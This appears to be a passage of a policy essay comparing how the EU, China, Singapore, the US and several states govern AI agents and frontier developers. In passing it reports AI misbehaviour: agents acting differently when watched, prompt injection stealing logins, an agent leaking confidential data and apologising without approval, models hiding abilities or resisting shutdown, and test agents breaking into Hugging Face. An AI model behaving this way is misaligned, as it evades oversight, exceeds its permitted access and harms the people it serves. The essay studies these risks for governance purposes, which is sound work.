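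Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits and to interpret and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

This assumes that people can follow what the system is doing and that stopping it leaves things in a safe state. A factory press can meet both conditions, and so can software that only makes recommendations. But suppose the housing agent sends out offers overnight, and several families have signed tenancies by morning. Stopping the agent would prevent further offers, but the council could reverse the signed tenancies only by moving people out of their new homes.

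An automatic shutdown responds only to events its designer specified in advance, and an autonomous agent may meet situations that nobody anticipated. Some research also indicates that agents can behave well when they expect people to be watching and differently when they don't, which would make monitoring less reliable.

Supporters of the Act could answer that a provider can design for these conditions. The housing agent could hold each offer for a day, giving a person time to press stop before anyone relied on it. Article 14 would then be workable but expensive. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that closer supervision would undercut the main attraction of an agent, which is that nobody has to watch it closely. In areas such as housing, hiring and credit, lawmakers may have intended agents to be slower and more expensive.

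Gardhouse and colleagues make a more precise criticism, that nothing clearly obliges deployers to implement the oversight measures providers specify for them. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must monitor the system, follow the provider's instructions and appoint competent people to oversee it, so a court might decide that measures written into the instructions are compulsory. It would be simpler for the law to require deployers to implement them, since deployers usually decide which tools and permissions an agent has.

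These criticisms are based on the text, not on enforcement. The high-risk requirements will not apply until December 2027, so no authority has yet had to decide how they apply to an agent.

### Misuse, privacy and equity

The Act's most specific duties on misuse fall on the developers of the most capable models. Providers of high-risk agents face more general cybersecurity requirements, which list attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the list does not reflect prompt injection, even though hidden instructions on a web page led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details. The objection is fairly weak because the list is not exhaustive and a planted instruction is arguably an input designed to make a model err. It is harder to see how the Act would deal with a hijacked agent that does harm through a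 long series of individually innocuous steps.

On privacy, Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to manage the data they use for training, validation and testing. But agents also gather personal data while they work, and may carry it from one setting to another. An assistant booking a medical appointment may need to share its user's medical history with the clinic, but not their finances. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a startup's agent that revealed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology without approval. The General Data Protection Regulation still governs personal data, so EU law may cover what the AI Act leaves out.

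The Act addresses equity mainly through an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which some deployers must complete before using a high-risk system. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, even if an agent runs their entire recruitment process. Deployers that complete an assessment must update it when circumstances change, but an agent's behaviour may shift without any obvious event to prompt an update. Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise the Act for relying on non-binding provisions to spread the benefits of agents, though binding ones would be a lot to expect of a law modelled on product safety rules.

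Gardhouse and Oueslati propose adding agent-specific detail under the Act, a general law, rather than amending it or passing a new statute on agents. They want the Act's technical standards to explain how a provider can meet the oversight requirement for an autonomous agent, manage data the agent collects as it works, and measure accuracy on open-ended tasks. They also want the EU's AI Office to issue guidance for model developers, including on harm that arises from interactions between agents even when no single output is harmful. Gardhouse and colleagues add that regulators need more technical expertise and capacity, which better drafting cannot supply.

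### Agent-specific rules so far

China has gone further than the EU in writing policy that names agents. On 8 May 2026, three authorities, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued a document on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The document covers safety and technical standards, but also promotes agents by identifying 19 uses for them in fields such as scientific research and industry.

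News reports differ on the legal status of China's AI agent document. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a regulatory framework. Xinhua calls the document "implementation guidelines", and the China newsletter Sinocism translates the term as "implementation opinions". In China, opinions normally set policy for officials to carry out, while companies' legal duties come from laws, regulations and formal measures.

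The text is therefore best read as a plan for rules. According to City News Service, sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The authorities also plan a national platform that gives each agent a digital identity so that its actions can be traced. China's general AI legislation was also still in preparation, and the State Council's work plan for 2026 called for faster progress on it, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

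More detailed documents followed within weeks. In June China introduced its first national standard for connecting agents, which includes "digital ID cards", as Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. China's national standards are compulsory only when the authorities issue them as mandatory, and Cao calls this one a guideline. In July Chinese internet companies signed a self-regulatory pact on how agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

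None of these Chinese documents is a binding statute on agents, and the EU does not have one either. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents and describes the Commission's thinking on the subject as preliminary. Singapore's framework is voluntary, and the Hawley–Murphy proposal on hacking by agents is only a bill. Narrower binding rules exist, such as the provisions on electronic agents in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act.

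A country may regulate some parts of an agent's work closely and ignore others, so asking whether it has an "agent law" can also be misleading. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) examine how much of an AI system's operation is covered by regulation in six jurisdictions. They divide that operation into eight layers, from the source data to the new data that an action generates, with separate layers for the agent's reasoning, its tools, and its decisions and actions. A strong data protection law might therefore cover the source data but barely apply to the tools.

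This kind of comparison helps locate gaps, but it is not a measurement. Gardhouse and colleagues describe their vocabulary as their own, not an established taxonomy. Any rating of a law's reach also depends on how the rater interprets the law. Someone who thinks Article 14 compels deployers to carry out oversight measures would rate the AI Act more highly on actions than Gardhouse and colleagues would.

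### The trouble with the word "agent"

A statute on agents would have to define them, and current definitions differ. The Chinese document, in Xinhua's summary, describes systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The European Commission finds broad agreement only that an agent takes in information from its environment and acts on it in ways that may affect that environment, a description that also fits a smart thermostat. The Chinese definition might exclude an agent that deletes its memory after every task, even if that agent could empty a bank account.

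The Commission also notes that people use the term inconsistently and that the boundary between agents and other AI is still changing. Chinese has several competing terms, and DigiChina's *Lexicon* records different ones even in publications from the same government-backed research academy.

A law built on the word "agent" could date quickly. Lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late in the negotiations, as that technology became prominent, and critics already fault the Act for not anticipating agents. A statute passed now would reflect the agents of 2026. It would also give companies a reason to call their products "workflow automation", or to add a token approval step that brings them just below the law's threshold for autonomy.

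This is a serious objection to basing a law on the word "agent", but it does not rule out every definition. The 1999 definition of an electronic agent has lasted because it does not depend on how a program works. A definition that required memory or a language model would be much more likely to go out of date.

### Rules about permissions and actions

Supporters of new rules can avoid most of this problem by regulating what a system can do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governance should focus more on the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour, and draw more on areas of law that already regulate those settings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. The inventory of external actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend would be a natural starting point.

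Darapaneni and colleagues propose organising such rules by adding "action control" to traditional access control, which determines which data a system may use. Action control determines what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take, and the check happens at the moment of action. For example, an agent might be allowed to read supplier contracts and recommend a new one but not to sign it.

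According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese document similarly proposes separating decisions that only people may make, decisions that an agent may make with authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make on its own. Even the AI Act has a provision of this kind, although it applies to models and not to the agents built on them. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer, it can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools.

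In the fan manufacturer's case, a rule could require any business that lets software make contracts to cap the software's total spending and to have a person approve any commitment above a certain size that the business cannot cancel. The order for 480,000 motors would then have waited until morning for a manager's approval. The rule would not need to mention agents, and it would also apply to a stock-ordering program from the 1990s.

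Such rules are harder to write for agents with very general tools. Permission to order motors is easy to describe and limit, but permission to use a web browser or run code covers so many actions that a regulator would learn little from seeing it on a list. The deployer would need to set finer limits, such as which websites the agent may log in to and which systems it may change, and keep them up to date.

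Permissions may also fail to prevent harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. Each petrol station in Germany was allowed to change its own prices, and a hijacked agent could do damage through steps that are each allowed. A law covering these cases would have to address the combined effect of many actions, often taken by different companies' systems.

Requiring a spending limit for all software is close to what supporters of general law want, because the requirement is technology-neutral. But it would still be a new legal duty, since existing contract law left the manufacturer free to set no total limit.

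## The case for voluntary guidance that is revised often

A government that wants businesses to cap their agents' spending could recommend a cap in guidance long before a legislature passed a law requiring one. Supporters of voluntary guidance think most policy on agents should work this way for now. A few principles would stay fixed, such as keeping a person responsible for every agent. Practical details, such as which permissions to limit and what to record, would go in documents that can be revised within months.

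The main argument for voluntary guidance is that nobody yet knows much about how to run agents well. An official who writes a detailed rule today will probably get part of it wrong. In a statute, that mistake may bind a whole industry for years, whereas firms can ignore bad advice and its author can withdraw it. This fits Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct. Guidance also produces evidence, because firms that try it can report how it went. The drawback is that firms can also ignore good advice.

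### Singapore's framework

Singapore is a good example because its government has already revised its guidance on agents. IMDA published version 1.0 of its framework on 22 January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly. Both versions address organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and divide the advice into the same four parts.

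The first part is about limiting risk before an agent starts work. A firm should estimate how likely the agent is to go wrong and how much damage it could do. The risk depends, for example, on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and on whether anyone can undo its actions. The firm should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA gives the example of a payroll agent run by Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

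The second part keeps people accountable. Firms should decide who is responsible for what, within the company and among its suppliers. They should also require a person's approval before an agent takes a high-stakes or irreversible action, and when it does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

The third part covers testing, gradual release and monitoring. In a trial by Google and several Singaporean agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need. The testers examined its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. The fourth part deals with users, who should know what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who work with agents also need enough training to spot common failures and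 do the job themselves if the agent is unavailable.

This advice would have helped the fan manufacturer. Both versions warn that a wrong inventory figure can lead to orders for too much stock, and they recommend human approval for irreversible or atypical actions. The order for motors was irreversible and atypical. But the advice is voluntary, so the manufacturer would have broken no rule by not reading it.

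### What changed in four months

IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, and it grew from under 30 pages to 53.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (January 2026) | Version 1.5 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four parts | The same four parts |
| Limits on action-space | Only the tools and data that the task needs | The same, with a preference for limits that software enforces over written instructions to the agent |
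| Accountability | The deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agent | The same |
| Multi-agent risks | Two short examples | A separate section on miscoordination, conflict, collusion and the uncontrolled spread of agents within a firm |
| Protocols | Formats for reaching tools and other agents | Adds formats for agents that shop and pay |
| Roles in the supply chain | One group of "system providers" | Separates companies that provide platforms from those that build systems or apps |
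| Checks on human reviewers | Regular audits, with no measures suggested | Audits that track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond |
| Changes to a running agent | Continuous testing | Adds a formal review, which is stricter for riskier changes |
| Case studies | None | 15 |

The unchanged content covers who is responsible and what kind of thing to limit. Most of the new content describes current products or working methods. Such detail dates quickly, as one small edit shows. In January IMDA mentioned efforts to build OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account, into the protocol that connects agents to tools, and by May the text referred to OAuth 2.1.

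The new checks on reviewers are a more substantial improvement. People who approve an agent's requests all day tend to trust it too much, especially if it has been reliable, and may end up approving everything. Version 1.0 told firms to audit human oversight but not how. Version 1.5 suggests that a reviewer who almost never rejects a request, or who answers within seconds, may have stopped reading. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes few bad requests. A firm could get a clearer answer by occasionally inserting a request that any careful reviewer would refuse. If firms find that this test works better, IMDA can add it to the next version.

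The revision did less for agents that belong to different organisations. Chmura (2026), in *Agentic AI*, had criticised version 1.0 within days of its release for not resolving systemic risks that extend beyond a single organisation. IMDA now describes such risks, including collusion between rival firms' pricing agents, and warns that a firm cannot easily test how its agents will behave with outside systems it cannot inspect. But most of its suggested controls, such as limiting the memory agents share, assume that one organisation runs the whole system. The drug company MSD, one of the case studies, largely avoids the problem by confining each vendor's agents to that vendor's own platform by default. IMDA was able to describe the wider risk within four months, but it cannot solve it by advising one deployer at a time.

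Four months is too short to show much about which content lasts. The same agency wrote both versions and had little reason to abandon its own structure so soon. It also numbered the new version 1.5, so it probably meant to refine the text rather than rethink it. IMDA's 2020 general framework for AI allows a longer comparison. Its four areas were internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with the people affected. Human responsibility and openness with users have therefore lasted six years, through the arrival of large language models. The 2020 framework had no separate heading for limits on what a system may do, at a time when most AI systems made predictions or recommendations and left the action to someone else. That principle is newer, but it should remain useful as long as AI systems act for themselves.

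### Agent standards in the United States

Other authorities have chosen guidance over binding rules. In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme on agents in February. NIST has no power to regulate AI companies, but many firms follow its security frameworks.

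Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST helps industry write technical standards, supports open protocols that let agents work together, and researches agents' security and identity. The initiative's stated aims include wide adoption of agents and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so it promotes the technology as well as making it safer.

| Subject | Published in 2026 | Still pending |
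|---|---|---|
| Agents' identity and permissions | A concept paper in February and ten design principles in October | Demonstrations for businesses and consumers, and a detailed practice guide |
| Incidents while developers train or evaluate agents | Ten voluntary practices in October | Possible later work on training and evaluation |
| Other AI incidents | A report on a workshop held in May | An update of NIST's main incident-response guide, and guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents |

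Booth (2026), writing with two NIST colleagues and a researcher from the non-profit MITRE, published the ten design principles on 27 October in a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The system that decides what an agent may do should be separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try. There should also be a record of the agent's actions that it cannot alter.

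A planted instruction might cause a purchasing agent to act as if its spending limit had doubled, but a separate payment system would still apply the old limit. Another problem is that shared passwords can make it impossible to tell which agent acted, or for whom.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, includes practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions without instruction and get around their operator's controls. The three agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how developers carry out these practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the May workshop worried about automated attacks and agent failures that unfold faster than people can respond. NIST therefore plans to look also at how firms should monitor and log what AI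 systems do.

The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Biometric Update. The NIST centre that runs the programme, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also has a new name. A policy that cited the centre by its old name went out of date within months, for reasons unrelated to agents.

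NIST's principles overlap heavily with those of Singapore's IMDA, which also wants each agent to have a unique identity tied to an accountable person or department, with narrow permissions and complete records. Agreement between two governments is better evidence of what will last than consistency within one agency's guidance. This evidence is still limited, because both drew on established computer security, where giving each user the least access necessary is a very old idea. But that principle has remained in use through many generations of software, which counts in its favour.

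The American programme also shows that voluntary guidance can be slow. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and the ten principles came eight months after it. The practice guide on how to apply them was still to come. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. Guidance can set a goal before the means to meet it exist, whereas a statute that did so might immediately put every deployer in breach.

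### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

One objection to voluntary guidance is that nobody has to follow it. Careful firms will read it, but the careless firms that need it more won't. Supporters reply that customers, regulators and courts can give guidance force without waiting for a new statute.

Contracts are the most direct way. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which cites Singapore's framework and NIST's initiative, lists terms a business can demand from its agent's provider, including caps on transactions, a way to reverse actions, and records good enough to reconstruct what the agent did. The contract can also set out which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval, and which it may never take. If the fan manufacturer had negotiated such a list, someone would have had to decide how large a commitment the agent could make.

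However, a contract binds only the parties to it. The manufacturer's agreement with its software vendor would place no duties on the supplier's sales agent. Contracts are therefore least useful where strangers' agents interact on the open internet. Small firms may also have to accept a vendor's standard terms, and consumers almost always do.

Large buyers and regulators have more influence. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but frequently affect procurement standards and what supervisors expect of regulated firms. A company that wants to sell agents to a bank may therefore have to follow them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that Singapore has also proposed guidelines on what its regulator expects of financial institutions that use AI, including agents. These are also non-binding, but a bank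 has good reason to take its supervisor's expectations seriously.

Courts can use guidance to decide whether a firm took reasonable care. If an agent causes damage that a spending cap would have prevented, the injured party can point out that official guidance recommended such limits. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may use another voluntary NIST document, on AI and cybersecurity, as a benchmark in this way. This is a law firm's forecast about a draft, so it doesn't show that courts have used guidance this way.

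Following common practice also does not guarantee that a court will find a firm careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A business could follow every recommendation in an official framework and still lose its case if a cheap and effective safeguard had become available since the last revision.

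A legislature can also give guidance legal effect while leaving its content to someone else. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself by showing that it found a violation through internal review and that it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. NIST can therefore change what the defence requires without any vote in Texas. This keeps the law current, but it gives some control over a state law to a federal agency that Texans cannot vote out.

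Two firms writing a contract face the same choice. If they agree to follow version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, their duties are certain but will become outdated. If they agree to follow the framework as IMDA revises it, the agency can change their obligations without knowing the contract exists. A sensible compromise is to name a dated version and require both firms to review each new one within a few months.

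The wording of guidance makes it harder to enforce by any of these routes. IMDA mostly tells organisations what they "should consider", and a court could hardly find that a firm failed to consider a spending limit if its managers had discussed one. Somebody has to turn the advice into a requirement that a third party can check, such as a manager's approval for any order above €50,000. A business is well placed to choose that figure for its own agents because it knows its usual orders and what it can afford to lose, whereas a legislature would have to choose one figure for fan manufacturers and supermarkets alike.

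### Authors who can weaken their own guidance

A body that can freely revise its guidance can also weaken it. The changes that IMDA lists for version 1.5 add to or refine the earlier advice, and none openly relaxes it. But IMDA does not have to follow the framework itself, so relaxing it would not reduce IMDA's own obligations. The leading AI developers' safety frameworks are a harder test of whether guidance gets weakened, because the developers have to follow what they write. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company will test its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them.

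Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that model so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It also committed Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which gives outsiders more information but does not replace the promise.

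In April 2025, OpenAI tightened some parts of its *Preparedness Framework* and loosened others. It began to examine new risks, including models that copy themselves or deliberately hide their abilities during tests, but stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks the framework tracks. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but the company makes that judgement itself.

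Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, mainly by expanding it. It added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks and paid more attention to models that might resist their operators' attempts to change them or shut them down.

These histories largely confirm the objection. The companies covered new risks as they learned about them, as supporters of flexible guidance would hope. But they weakened some of their most important promises when keeping them might have put a company behind its competitors, which is when a promise to pause matters most. Flexible guidance is therefore better for working out how to do something than for making a company do something it has strong commercial reasons to avoid.

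However, some loosening is reasonable. GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, gave its developers coding agents in October 2025 but at first barred the agents from connecting to outside tools. The developers then faced so many requests for approval that GovTech let them choose a setting in which agents run some commands without asking, inside a sandbox that limits the damage. With fewer requests to review, developers may well have paid more attention to those that remained. A rule against ever relaxing guidance would have blocked this change as well as the harmful ones.

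Readers can tell the difference only if the author explains each change. IMDA helpfully lists what is new in version 1.5, but a later copy of the same version is marked "Updated 5 June 2026" without identifying what changed in June. The edit may have been trivial, but a firm whose contract refers to version 1.5 cannot tell from the number which text it agreed to. Keeping a dated archive of every version, with a reason for each change, would take an author little effort. A law could require AI developers to keep one while letting them decide what their frameworks contain. A company could still abandon a promise, but it would have to do so publicly and explain why.

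## The case for regulating developers and slowing development

California already has a law of this kind. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework but lets them decide most of what it contains. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. These duties apply to the company regardless of what it sells, so the drafters did not have to define "agent".

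Some people want most policy on advanced AI to regulate the few companies that train the most capable models. Many of them also want to slow those companies down, because they doubt that lawmakers can keep up with the current pace of development. A government would need authority over the companies before it could slow them down, but it could also regulate them without doing so.

### Three state laws

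Under SB 53, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have most of the duties. Their frameworks must explain how they deal with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

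New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Have an independent audit every year from 2028 |

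New York's law also applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue, so it is unlikely to deter anyone on its own. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

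Audits matter because a company may not work from the document it publishes. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". It could then weaken the real one without having to explain the change to the state. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report well enough to stop a determined company from gaming it. Gaming would be harder if an auditor checked what the company does as well as what it has written.

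### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies by comparing this approach with regulating models or uses. Their example of a rule about models is SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improves its answers by spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding.

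Even measuring the computing used in training is difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing used for failed training runs, for generating artificial training data, and for anything the model learns after release. In a multi-agent system, hundreds of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, yet none would reach the computing threshold.

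Rules about how AI is used can apply much more widely than lawmakers intend. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. Rules about use also place duties on people who can do little about some of the worst risks. If a model learned during training to deceive people, its users probably won't be able to tell.

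One reason to regulate AI companies rather than individual models is that companies change more slowly, and legislators can understand a budget more easily than a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, regulating companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Agents are more like the bank's product because a developer can change the underlying model while customers are using it. Supervising the whole company can also address risks that no product rule would cover, such as sabotage by an employee or careless use of an unreleased model inside the firm.

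SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the law keeps a computing threshold, which the state only has to reassess each year, and warns that different laws may define a frontier model differently. The revenue test would miss a laboratory that spends billions of dollars of investors' money before it has anything to sell, which a spending test would catch.

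Any rule that selects developers by size assumes that the biggest spenders will keep building the most capable systems. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could keep track of the leading developers because training took huge and growing amounts of computing power and energy. If other methods let a small firm build an equally capable model, a spending threshold would fail to cover it, much as a computing threshold would.

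### Agents from small firms

Company-based rules do much less about the everyday agents that businesses buy or build. In the fan manufacturer's case, neither the manufacturer nor its supplier trains frontier models, and the forecasting company probably doesn't either. SB 53 might cover the developer of the model behind the purchasing agent. But a loss of nearly €13 million is far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the law would not have required anyone to limit the agent's orders.

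Supporters can reply that regulating a few developers still helps thousands of small firms. Since most agents run on a few companies' models, a safeguard in those models protects customers who couldn't build it themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan include prompt injection among the risks that a widely used AI system faces. If a regulator required developers to make their models more resistant to it, a small firm's negotiating agent would be less likely to reveal its owner's position to the other side.

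However, even the best model does not set its own permissions, so the purchasing agent could have used one and still placed its disastrous order. Gardhouse and colleagues agree with Ball and Ramakrishnan that rules built around a single model or system will miss many risks. They also describe a "many hands problem", in which several firms share responsibility for an agent and the provider's disclosures do not settle what each firm should do. Regulating the model's developer covers only one of those firms.

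The developer has even less influence when a small firm downloads a model and customises it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long warned that such models may end up with few guardrails. A duty on the original developer could affect what it releases, but not what others do with their copies.

A legislature could lower the threshold to include more firms, but a firm's size is a poor guide to what its agents can do. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue might use an agent only to summarise meetings, while a two-person startup's agent might be able to spend its customers' money. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave out small firms to spare them the cost and to concentrate the government's limited expertise on the most advanced systems. They do not propose company-based regulation as the only kind. A state that adopted it would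 still need to govern ordinary agents by other means, such as contract law or a requirement to limit their permissions.

### Slowing development

The case for slowing development starts from the pacing problem. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to slow down AI companies, including his own. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

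He also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, according to its website. The signatories believe that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. The signatories therefore want the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

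The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the letter's aim as the ability to brake if necessary, and reports that the signatories disagree about how to do it. The letter does not call for a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the industry are worried, but much weaker evidence that anyone knows how to pace development.

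In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons included AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

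In November he outlined legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report, describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, without waiting for its release.
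- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones.
- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

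The proposed wait is initially 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. If a company finished training a much stronger model on 1 March, it could use the model for safety research immediately, but could not use it to help develop its next frontier models until at least 30 April under a 60-day wait, or 30 May under a 90-day wait. Its staff could continue that work with older models in the meantime. The wait would therefore slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on its successor, without stopping development.

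Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. It will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require. Diario TI reports that he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Because Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, outsiders have good reason to want the longer wait written into law.

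Even 90 days is short for governance. IMDA and NIST each took longer to produce voluntary guidance. Consecutive waits or an extension would help only if officials used the extra time. The wait would also not slow the spread of agents built on existing models, so a manufacturer could still connect last year's model to its payment system. Pacing would give lawmakers more time to prepare for new capabilities, but it would help little with the permissions businesses are already granting to agents.

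Using a law to give lawmakers more time is also somewhat circular, since they would have to pass that law at their usual speed. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Amodei responds that companies should coordinate voluntarily while legislation proceeds, but he acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination raise legal problems and would need government support.

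Some critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei opposes a ban or a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop the technology first.

### The charge of regulatory capture

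David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape regulation to suit themselves. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, but the many firms that make small custom models cannot.

The argument about costs would be persuasive against a law that applied to everyone, but much less so against laws that start at $500 million in revenue or a plan that exempts smaller companies. A startup making a custom model to sort invoices would have no duties under either.

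Sacks's suspicion is more plausible when applied to the leading companies' rivals. A fast-growing company would reach the threshold just as it became a serious competitor, and a regulator that could block training could keep it from catching up. Officials would probably rely on the established laboratories' expertise to decide which capabilities were too dangerous. Anthropic's lobbying adds to the suspicion, because its draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. But in November Amodei wrote that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

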